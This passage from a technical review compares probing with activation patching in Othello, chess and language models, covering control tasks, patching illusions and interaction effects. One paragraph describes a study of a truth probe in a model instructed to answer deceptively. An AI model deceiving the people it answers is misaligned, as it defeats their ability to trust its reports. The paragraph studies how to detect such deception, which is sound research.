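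Mistakes by chess networks give more evidence about the gap between board and legality. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, an opponent program chose legal moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible, until the network replied with an illegal move. Only 19% of these illegal replies would have been legal on the board the probe decoded in the network trained in the ordinary way on 16 million human games, and 14% in the one trained on 10 million random games. So a wrong board doesn't seem to explain most of the mistakes. However, the probes read the last layer, and the network may have relied on a less accurate board in an earlier one.

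Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, remove this uncertainty by giving their network the complete position as input. They tested it on 1,000 puzzles with piece combinations that never occurred in training, such as three white queens. It made four illegal moves, all by misapplying the rule that a pinned piece has to stay put to shield its king from attack. During training, it learned to move only its own pieces before it learned which piece to choose. Legality may therefore be several features that a network learns separately, in which case a single legality column is too coarse. The differences between violations in Cao and colleagues' results also suggest this.

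### Changing legality and the board separately

The missing experiment would change the legal next moves while keeping the board readout the same, and then change the readout while keeping the legal moves the same. Activation patching can't do the first part in ordinary Othello because it would require two games with the same 64 relative labels but different legal next moves, and those labels determine the legal moves.

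With absolute labels (black and white), move legality can vary while the board stays fixed, but only if the player to move differs. Every move adds one disc, so two games that reach the same board have had the same number of moves, and the player to move can differ only if someone has passed. Changing the player to move also swaps "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square, so the relative board, which OthelloGPT's linear probes decode well, changes too.

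The rules limit which positions exist, but they don't limit which activations a researcher can create. Suppose v is a probe direction for "c3 is legal" at a middle layer. The researcher can remove everything in v that the board probes respond to:

v' = v − Pv

Here P projects onto the directions that separate the three labels on each square. There are two directions per square, so at most 128 in a space of 512 dimensions. Adding or subtracting v' leaves the board probes at that layer with exactly the same output. This would not help if the network kept a second copy of the board elsewhere in the vector, but a test by Singh and colleagues makes that less likely. After the sixth layer, they removed the two directions for each square and trained a new probe, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. (Always giving the most common label would normally do better than 33%, so the exact figure may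 owe something to how they trained the new probe.)

Subtracting v' should make c3 less likely if the network uses this representation of legality. Two checks are needed. First, board probes in later layers should still read the same board, since the edit could cause those layers to change the board representation. Second, the effect shouldn't come only from the direct path to the output. The residual stream carries the edit forward, so subtracting a·v' lowers the score for c3 by a(u · v') even if no later layer uses it. Only the change that remains after accounting for this direct effect shows that later layers use the feature. If none remains, the edit is a weaker version of editing the final vector, which is certain to lower the score.

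Whether c3 is legal depends on combinations of squares, which a linear probe can't compute exactly from a board that the network stores square by square. After the researcher removes the board directions, a clear legality direction should therefore appear only in layers where the pattern neurons have already detected these combinations. A simpler version of the experiment would repeat Singh and colleagues' ablations and run board probes on the later layers.

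A network trained on two sets of rules would make true pairs possible. In Chawla and colleagues' terms, the two games should share a starting board and an update rule and differ only in the validation rule, which determines the legal moves. For example, the second game could require every move to flank something along a row or column, so that a diagonal alone isn't enough. After c4, White could then play c5 or e3 but not c3. With a token at the start to identify the game, the same moves would lead to the same board but different legal moves. Swapping activations between the two runs should then add or remove c3 as a legal move in the network's output and leave the board readout unchanged. The researcher would have to exclude records in which either game forces a pass, because the boards could then differ. Swapping the whole residual vector would also transfer the game's identity, so the next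 step would be to swap only the components that respond to c3.

The variants that Chawla and colleagues trained don't quite allow this test, although one result comes close. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, then pushed its activations towards NoMidFlip in positions that could belong to either game. At the fifth layer, the push shifted the network's predictions towards moves legal in NoMidFlip but hardly changed the accuracy of the NoMidFlip board readout. However, the two games have the same validation rule, so their legal moves differ only when their boards do. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network keeps track of both boards and that the push changes how much weight each gets, so the result doesn't show a change in legality on a fixed board.

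DelFlank has a different validation rule, but it also has a different starting board and update rule. Pushing the network towards DelFlank worked best at the second and third layers, and it also changed the board readout. After a push at the second layer, the DelFlank board probe's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 77.4%.

Chess provides suitable pairs without any change to the rules. *Chess-World-Model* describes each position with 64 labels for the squares and 11 more for other facts, including whose turn it is, castling rights and whether an en passant capture is available. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces with the same player to move, but in one of them that player's king has moved and come back, so the player can no longer castle. A swap between these games should change whether castling is legal without changing the output of a 64-square probe. The researcher has to decide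 beforehand whether castling rights count as part of the state. If they do, the state again determines the legal moves, and the pair no longer separates state from legality.

The reverse experiment, changing the board but not the legal moves, is easy to set up in Othello. After c4, the researcher could erase the disc on c4, which leaves White's three legal moves unchanged, and compare this with an equally strong edit that recolours d4 and does change them. Later board probes should detect both edits, but only the second should change the predicted moves. A replay program can find many such pairs. If erasing c4 also shifted the predictions, the vector used to erase it might carry information about neighbouring squares, or the network might use the disc for something besides legality. Here too, probabilities are a better measure than the top squares.

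The usual measure of success, a correct list of legal next moves, isn't available when the feature is the legality of the played move. If White answers c4 with an illegal move to a1, the rules don't define the next board, so there is no such list to compare with the output. The researcher has to say in advance what the network should do differently if it uses this feature. Moves out of turn may be the best place to start. Because the game records don't show passes, the network might process such a move as a legal one by the other player, which would lead to different next-move predictions than an illegal move by the right player. An edit along the legality direction could then test whether the predictions shift from one set to the other.

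## When a feature can be read but changing it does little

Probing and intervention results do not always agree. The table shows the four possible combinations for one feature and the main explanations for each.

| | Changing the feature has the predicted effect | Changing the feature has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read it | The network represents the feature and can use it | The network doesn't use the feature; or it uses it at another layer or token, along another direction, or from a second copy; or the edit was poor |
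| A probe can't read it | The network uses the feature in a form that the probe misses; or the intervention changed something else | The network doesn't represent the feature; or both tests are faulty |

If a probe reads a feature easily but editing the feature changes little, the network may not use it. Researchers can conclude this only after checking other explanations. They can repeat the edit at other layers and tokens, swap the whole activation in case the edit used the wrong direction, and edit several places at once in case the network keeps a second copy. They can also try the same kind of edit on a feature that the network certainly uses. If that edit fails too, the method is probably at fault. The same control helps when both probing and editing fail, because those failures are evidence that the feature is absent only if both tests have worked on another feature of the same network.

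### The board at the last layer of a chess network

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* conflicts most sharply with the successful board edits. The researchers trained 24 chess networks and concluded that, in most of them, the board state extracted by a probe has no causal role in predicting the next move.

The researchers trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games (three random, three played by people or chess engines) and four training objectives. Half learned to predict the next token of each game, and half learned the full distribution of legal tokens. The researchers trained a linear board probe together with the network in half of each group, and fitted a probe afterwards for the rest. All 24 probes read the last of the network's 12 layers. The probes fitted afterwards were 82–97% accurate, and the jointly trained ones were 98–100%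 accurate.

An opponent program then played White against each network, making only legal moves, and tried to force a mistake. If the network chooses its moves from the board that the probe reads, positions that the probe misreads should also cause mistakes. The table gives the results for the network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games. "Any mistake" includes wrongly predicting that the game is over.

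| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with any mistake | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| To maximise the probe's error | 54.1% | 13.4% |
| To maximise the probability of an illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% |

In all 12 networks trained on random games, attacking the probe caused fewer mistakes than playing at random. The researchers take this as a sign that the probed board has little influence on the moves. But most of the mistakes in the network in the table are wrongly predicted endings. The attack on the probe caused illegal moves more often than random play did in 11 of the 12 networks, although in one of them the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. In the network in the table, games against this attack were also less than half as long on average, which left fewer chances for an illegal move. Confusing the probe therefore seems to go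 with illegal moves, though some positions may be hard for both the probe and the network.

Few of the illegal replies would have been legal on the board that the probe read, and this holds for all 12 networks trained on the larger datasets (8 to 16 million games), where the share was 2–19%. In the eight networks trained on 500,000 games, it was 26–58%. (These figures follow the table's caption. The running text describes the opposite ratio, which fits the argument less well.)

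These networks may still use the board despite the low shares. A network can represent the board correctly but misapply a rule, as in the mistakes with pinned pieces that Mészáros and colleagues found. The shares would also be too low if wrongly predicted endings were counted as illegal moves.

For the third piece of evidence, the researchers used gradients to calculate how the last layer's activation vector would have to change to reduce the probe's error and to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000 (a cosine similarity of at most 0.034). The researchers conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

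This conclusion is too strong. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so directions are nearly at right angles unless something aligns them. An average of 0.034 over 10,000 games is too large to be due to chance. But there is no benchmark for how much alignment to expect when a network uses a feature.

The gradients also measure errors, and not the information behind the predictions. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the gradient of the next-token loss is

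g = Uᵀ(p − y)

where U is the output map, p contains the predicted probabilities and y is the target. In ordinary training on random games, y is whichever legal move the random player happened to choose, so g mostly reflects that arbitrary choice. The probe's gradient has the same form, and it shrinks towards zero as the probe becomes perfect. All three networks with a cosine distance of 1.000 have probes whose accuracy rounds to 100.00%.

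The vocabulary is also small, with 71 tokens (64 squares, four promotion pieces and three markers), so g always lies in a space of at most 71 dimensions. The other 697 dimensions of the last layer can hold information that has no effect on the output.

Joint training made the board easier to read at the last layer but didn't help the networks trained on 10 million random games with the next-token objective choose legal moves. It raised the probe's accuracy on these networks from 95.5% to 100%, while the share of legal moves in ordinary games stayed almost the same (99.86% without joint training and 99.85% with it). The strongest attack also succeeded about as often with joint training as without it.

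However, only the output map comes after the last layer, and a linear map can't combine information about different squares to work out which moves are legal. The network would have to use the board in earlier layers, and a probe at the last layer would then read the board information left over. Karvonen's edits fit this explanation, since they worked well in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last one. The networks in that study learned from the same collection of 16 million human games as four of the 24 networks here.

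The results therefore support the narrower claim that the board representation in the last layer plays little part in choosing the move. To test the broader claim, researchers would have to edit the board representation in the middle layers of the same 24 networks.

### Features that remain after the network has used them

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports the same pattern in Othello. In an eight-layer network, linear probes read the relative board with 90.8% accuracy after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after each of the last three. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers took positions with two possible next moves and played one of them. They edited each layer separately so that the probe read the board that the other move would have produced. If an edit worked, the network's output should resemble the output after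 the other move.

Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, even though the probes there were at or near their best. The researchers suggest that the network has finished computing the board by the middle layers and uses it there to choose the next move.

A network with only one layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deeper network, but editing the board representation didn't change the predicted moves as intended. Edits at the last layer of a deep network have the same limitation, because in both cases only the output map can still use what the probe reads.

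The residual stream makes this mismatch likely, because information stays in it until a later layer removes it. A probe can still read a feature long after the last component that uses it. Researchers who choose the layer where the probe is most accurate and test their edits only there may well conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

An intervention can also have little effect because it comes too early. The vision transformer in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* predicts the number of objects in an image from a single token, called CLS. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the token between images changed the prediction only when done in the final layers. The researchers suggest that attention in the middle layers is still writing information about the objects into the token, so later layers overwrite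 the swapped value.

The same network also has the opposite mismatch, where a swap works but a probe does poorly. The researchers compared an image of two objects with a copy that contained only one of them. In the middle layers, they moved the activation at the shared object from the two-object image to the one-object image, and the predicted count rose from one to two. The activation must therefore carry some information about the rest of the image, although probes at object positions in these layers read the count poorly.

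The probe may do poorly because it targets the exact total. When the first image had four objects and the second had one, swapping the shared object raised the count only to two. If these activations contain partial evidence about the total, a probe for the exact count targets slightly the wrong feature, as the early linear probes for black and white discs did.

### Opponent moves in the Leela chess network

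Information may also be stored somewhere other than where researchers edit. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tested whether Leela's network represents future moves in chess puzzles. The network has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. Probes could find the destination squares of both players' future moves, and their accuracy generally peaked around the 13th of 15 layers.

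The study swapped the activation at one square for the activation from a slightly altered board on which the original best move is no longer best. Swaps at the destination of the player's own third move often made the network less likely to choose the correct first move, as did swaps at the destination of the fifth move in most types of puzzle. But swaps at the destinations of the opponent's second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, provided that no other move in the sequence shared the square.

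It would be odd if such a strong chess network made no use of the opponent's replies. The study suggests that it uses them indirectly, in a way the swaps don't capture. For example, the network might store information about a reply on other squares. Or the opponent's best reply might be the same on both boards, so a swap couldn't change it even if the network relied on it heavily.

Some of the probe accuracy on the second move also doesn't depend on anything the network has learned, because probes on a randomly initialised network did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. The result for the fourth move is better evidence that the network represents the opponent's replies, although probes were less accurate on it than on the player's own fifth move.

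### Directions that are good for reading and poor for editing

Even at the right layer and token, the direction a probe finds may not be the one that controls the output. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied categories such as "cetacean" for dolphins and "Japan" for Tokyo. They calculated one direction for each category and used it for both reading and editing. To read an item's category, they chose the one whose direction had the largest inner product with the item's activation. To edit it, they subtracted the true category's direction and added another category's, at the last token of the item's name and in every layer. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new category a higher probability than the old one.

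The table shows the share of correct readings and successful edits in two of their five subject areas.

| Model | Organisms, reading | Organisms, editing | Research topics, reading | Research topics, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

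For organisms, readings were slightly more accurate in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but edits succeeded less than a quarter as often. Sakata and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what a model encodes and what it uses, which is true of these particular directions but can't be the whole explanation. The test included only items that the models had already categorised correctly, so each model must use category information in some form that the edits probably missed.

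The edits may have had little effect because they changed only the last token of each name, so later layers could still get the original category from earlier tokens. The directions may also have been poor. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all five areas, directions from a standard linear classifier scored 0.55 for reading and 0.35 for editing, while the directions that Sakata and colleagues calculated scored 0.75 and 0.56. A better method for finding directions might raise the scores for Qwen3 14B too.

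Some of the information read with these directions also seems too general to control the answer. When Sakata and colleagues calculated directions with a method fitted to one subject area and tested them in another, reading often still worked fairly well, but edits succeeded far less often. The size of the edit alone doesn't explain the successes within an area, since edits along random directions of the same length succeeded only 0.14% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B.

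A single probe direction can also combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 16,384 components. If component i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then the reading of a probe with weights w is roughly

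w · x ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Components with a large w · dᵢ can strongly influence the reading. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components a second time by how strongly each affects the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Only two components were in the top 16 of both rankings.

They then removed different sets of 16 components and measured how often the model's answer changed:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
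|---|---|
| The full probe direction | 18.1% |
| Components that rank high for both the probe and the output | 12.1% |
| The 16 components most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random components | 0.7% |

The direction as a whole affects the answer, but the components most aligned with it account for only part of the effect. Components that ranked high only for the probe mostly changed the probe's reading. This is another reason not to check an edit by rerunning the same probe.

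The effect may also have little to do with truth. In a separate run with 800 statements, removing the shared components changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These components might just make the word "True" more likely. Tiwari and colleagues present the result as control over the output, not as a way to restore honesty. So a successful intervention doesn't show that the probe's label is correct.

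### When a patch has an effect for the wrong reason

Interventions can also suggest that a network uses a direction when it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

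where h comes from the run that the researcher changes and h′ from the other run.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs its own input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

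1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the run we change and (5, 0, 5) in the other, so the difference is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along v is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The patch succeeds completely, even though v doesn't include the unit that normally carries the signal, because variation in the disconnected first unit activates the dormant second one.

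Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used gradient descent to find the direction in one MLP whose patch had the strongest effect. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%, even though that part had no effect when patched alone. A direction found in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test (127.5%, compared with 140.7% before), and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

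In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The small network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that v carries the signal and the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. The network's outputs are the same under both descriptions, so they give no reason to prefer one. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which is harder to justify.

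In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally why patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. They prove that if one splits an activation into parts at right angles, the effect of patching the whole is, to a first approximation, the sum of the effects of patching the parts. The sum is exact in the small network. Patching the third unit changes the output by +4, patching v by +4, and patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −4, which add up to +4, the effect of patching everything. By the same reasoning, the rest of the MLP activation in GPT-2 should have an effect of about −55%, since 46.7 − 54.7 = −8.

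Patching part of an activation has more effect than patching the whole when the rest of the activation shifts the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select such parts. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a learned direction changed a small language model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place.

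This seems to settle part of the dispute. The excess comes largely from the training objective, as Wu and colleagues suspected, but it is still misleading to treat the larger effect as better evidence that the network uses the direction.

Othello edits are less exposed to this problem because researchers fit the probe vectors to the board rather than to the network's output. But they often choose the strength of an edit by its effect, as Lee and colleagues did, and a strong edit could move the activations outside their normal range and affect the output in ways that don't occur in ordinary play.

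### What patching one place at a time can miss

The opposite error occurs when a network uses a feature but patching it has no effect. Suppose a network stores two copies of a feature, a and b, and either copy is enough to produce the output:

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a network stores two copies of a feature and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Normally both copies are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. A researcher who patches one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

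*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* proves a general version of this. Suppose one site has the normal value a₀ and feeds into a second site, whose value is b = ma + c. Patching the first site lets the second recompute, so b always equals ma + c. Patching the second site leaves a at a₀. The term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is therefore zero in every experiment that patches one site. Adding any multiple of it to the formula for the output changes none of the results. With two separate copies that are both normally 1, m is 0 and the term is (a − 1)(b − 1), which is exactly the interaction in the example.

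Single-site patching can miss more such interactions as the number of sites grows. A polynomial of degree 3 in k variables has (k+1)(k+2)(k+3)/6 coefficients, but patching one site at a time can determine at most 3k + 1 independent combinations of them. For two sites, this is at most 7 of the 10 needed, which leaves at least 30% undetermined. For five sites, it is at most 16 of 56, which leaves at least 71.4% undetermined.

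These figures apply only to connections of the form b = ma + c. If a softmax connects the two sites, no polynomial term can stay completely hidden, and if a normalisation step connects them, only terms of degree 5 or higher can. In the tests on real language models, single-site patching always had some sensitivity to cubic interactions, but usually much less than joint patching had.

The proposed solution is to measure the interaction directly. If Y is the output, the contrast is

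T = Y(both changed) − Y(only a changed) − Y(only b changed) + Y(neither changed)

When only a changes, the researcher has to hold b at its normal value, because ordinary patching would allow b to be recomputed. T is zero if the two effects are additive. In the two-copy example, T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

For two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small that help with the name-completion task, T was typically 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, and the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. Single-site results were therefore reliable for this part of the network on average, but less reliable for particular activations. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to the numerical noise.

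Editing several layers also works better than editing one, but how much better seems to depend on the network. Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits in later layers of OthelloGPT, whereas editing a single well-chosen layer was nearly enough in Karvonen's eight-layer chess network.

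## Discriminant cells: showing that the evidence is specific

Even when a probe reads a feature and an edit changes the output as predicted, both results may have little to do with that feature in particular. The argument for this worry has four steps:

1. A network's activations contain so much information that a probe can read many features from them, including ones that the network never uses.
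2. A strong edit disturbs many of the network's outputs, whichever feature the researcher wants to change.
3. So if both tests succeed on the state of d4, the network may represent that square, or it may just have rich activations and outputs that are easy to disturb.
4. Only a test for which these two explanations predict different results can tell them apart.

The reasoning is sound, so its strength depends on how far steps 1 and 2 hold for board-game models. Step 1 is harder to dismiss than step 2, which is a small threat when success requires one particular output. For example, turning d4 from "yours" to "mine" after c4 has to remove one legal move, add three particular others and keep the remaining two. A general disturbance would hardly ever do that, and the best Othello edits come very close to the required output on average. Step 2 is a larger threat when researchers count any change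 in the output as a success.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

Step 1 has an exact version. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce without error. In d dimensions, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × the sum of (N−1 choose k) for k = 0 to d−1

out of 2^N possible labellings. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. For four points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

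Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose we add one point to the N we already have. Every separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with either label if some dividing plane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of the plane then puts the point on whichever side we like. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings, and

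C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

When N = 2d, the sum covers exactly half of a row of Pascal's triangle, so a linear classifier can fit half of all labellings. OthelloGPT's residual vectors have 512 dimensions. If the vectors for 1,024 positions are in general position, a linear probe can therefore perfectly fit half of all their possible labellings, most of which are meaningless. The share given by the formula falls sharply around this number, from more than 99.99% for 900 positions to about 1% for 1,100.

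Held-out testing deals with this kind of richness. Cover also studied when the training labels leave the class of a new point ambiguous, meaning that some of the planes that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random separable labellings of 1,024 points in 512 dimensions, a new point is ambiguous about 95% of the time, so a perfect fit to the training positions is almost no guide to the next one. With 100,000 points, almost no random labelling is separable. Nanda and colleagues' board probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge and then decoded the board in new games almost perfectly, which chance fits can't explain.

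Testing on held-out games can't detect two problems. New games contain the same 60 moves as the training games, so a probe can carry over anything it has memorised about particular moves. New games also follow the same rules, so a probe that actually reads a different feature correlated with the intended one will keep giving the right answers.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

The memorisation problem first came up in research on language models. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. Hewitt and Liang also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probes to predict it. Because a word's tag never changed, a probe could do well on new sentences by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy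 on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real task, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one, but the large nonlinear probe can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

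*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later criticised this design because a word like "love" always gets the same control tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The control task is therefore easier to solve by memorisation than the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the control score measures. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. A high control score may come partly from the activations, and not only from the probe, if they make it easy to tell which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which also accounts for the effort the probe needs.

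Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is too strong, because selectivity corrects for the probe's ability to memorise labels, but the probe may still rely on a correlated feature.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Its controls address what seemed the most likely confound, the activation's position in the chain. Patching in early activations succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the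 shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

The shuffled control has a close equivalent in Othello. If we shuffle the true boards among games that have reached the same move number, a probe can learn only how often each square is empty, "mine" or "yours" at that stage. Nanda and colleagues' most-common-state baseline of 61.8% estimates nearly the same thing without training a probe.

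An untrained network provides a different comparison. The table gives the best linear probe for each network.

| Feature and network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board, relative labels | 99.6% | 37.0% |
| Chess board, 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Chess board, 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Player skill in chess, 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Player skill in chess, 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

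The untrained baseline for Othello is suspiciously low. On average, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty during a game, so a probe that always answers "empty" would get about 47%. The baseline may therefore come from a poorly fitted probe or a different scoring method, so the large gap between it and 99.6% isn't good evidence of specificity.

Karvonen's chess figures are more useful because they use the same baseline, an untrained network, for both board state and player skill. With that baseline as the null on the common scale, the trained 16-layer network beats it on both features, scoring 0.98 for the board but only 0.69 for skill. Oddly, the skill probes on untrained networks became more accurate in deeper layers. Perhaps each untrained attention layer mixes in more of the earlier moves, and clues about skill are spread over the whole game.

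### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest discriminant result for Othello probes comes from labelling the same discs in two ways. Nanda and colleagues compared linear probes for relative labels with linear and nonlinear probes for absolute labels, all in one network.

| Probe and labels | Earliest layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
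| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probes failed to read the absolute colours, even though the nonlinear probes found that information in the activations. Linear probes therefore don't succeed on every feature that the activations contain information about, so the richness of the activations alone would not explain their success on the relative labels.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the failure. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

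colour = m × t

A weighted sum of m and t can't reproduce their product. If all four combinations are about equally common, neither number alone predicts the colour. A linear probe can then recognise empty squares but only guess the colour of the rest. About 47% of squares are empty, so it should be right on roughly 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73.5%, of squares. The observed accuracy is only slightly higher, at 74.4% to 75.0% from the second layer tested onwards. More layers don't help, as we would expect if the network keeps m and t but rarely multiplies them.

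Here too, the more powerful probe gives less specific evidence. The nonlinear probe can compute the product itself, so it predicts both kinds of label well, and its accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

Edits don't separate the two labellings either, so linear probing is the only test that does. Li and colleagues edited boards through a nonlinear probe for absolute colours, and their edits worked about as well as edits along the "mine" and "yours" directions. At any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so both edits have the same target board.

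This evidence has two limits. Nanda and colleagues tried relative labels only after linear probes for absolute colours had failed, so they did not predict the contrast. The contrast also has not been found in chess. Karvonen trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, and t never changes within a set, so relative and absolute labels are equivalent. Davis and colleagues used absolute colours for all moves, and their linear probes still read the board reliably. Chess pieces never change colour and often stay on their own side of the board, so relative labels may be less useful to a chess network.

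### Controls for edits

The simplest control for an edit is a random vector of the same length. Davis and colleagues scaled every edit in their chess network to half the length of the normalised residual vector. Much smaller edits did almost nothing, and edits ten times as large made the network output nonsense. At the chosen scale, the network's top move stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with random vectors, but in only 0.05% with probe vectors.

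This is good evidence against a general version of step 2, since not every edit of this strength disturbs the output. But a random vector is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any direction the network uses, so most of the edit probably has no effect. A probe vector points along directions in which activations vary, and even one for an irrelevant feature might have more effect than a random vector. Vectors of equal length evidently don't disturb the output equally, since the activations that Davis and colleagues added from later in the same game also had this length, and they cut the probability on legal moves from 0.997 to 0.550.

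Each probe edit deleted the piece that the network was about to move, so the top move had to change if the edit worked. A stricter test would delete a piece irrelevant to the top move and check that the move stays the same.

One of Davis and colleagues' examples comes closer to showing a specific effect, though it is only one example. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5 with the pawn on e4. They edited four squares at once so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. On that board, the e4 pawn has nothing to capture and can't advance. The edited network gave almost no probability to moving it and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The edit didn't touch e4 or d2, so its effect had to come from how the network relates pieces to one another.

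The direction of a probe trained on the same activations but with meaningless labels would be a closer match than a random vector. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to measure how strongly a language model's training loss responds to changes along a concept's probe directions. They first compare the result with what a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would give. They then subtract the result for a control-task probe, because a probe for random labels can also find directions that matter to the loss. The same subtraction would work for edits.

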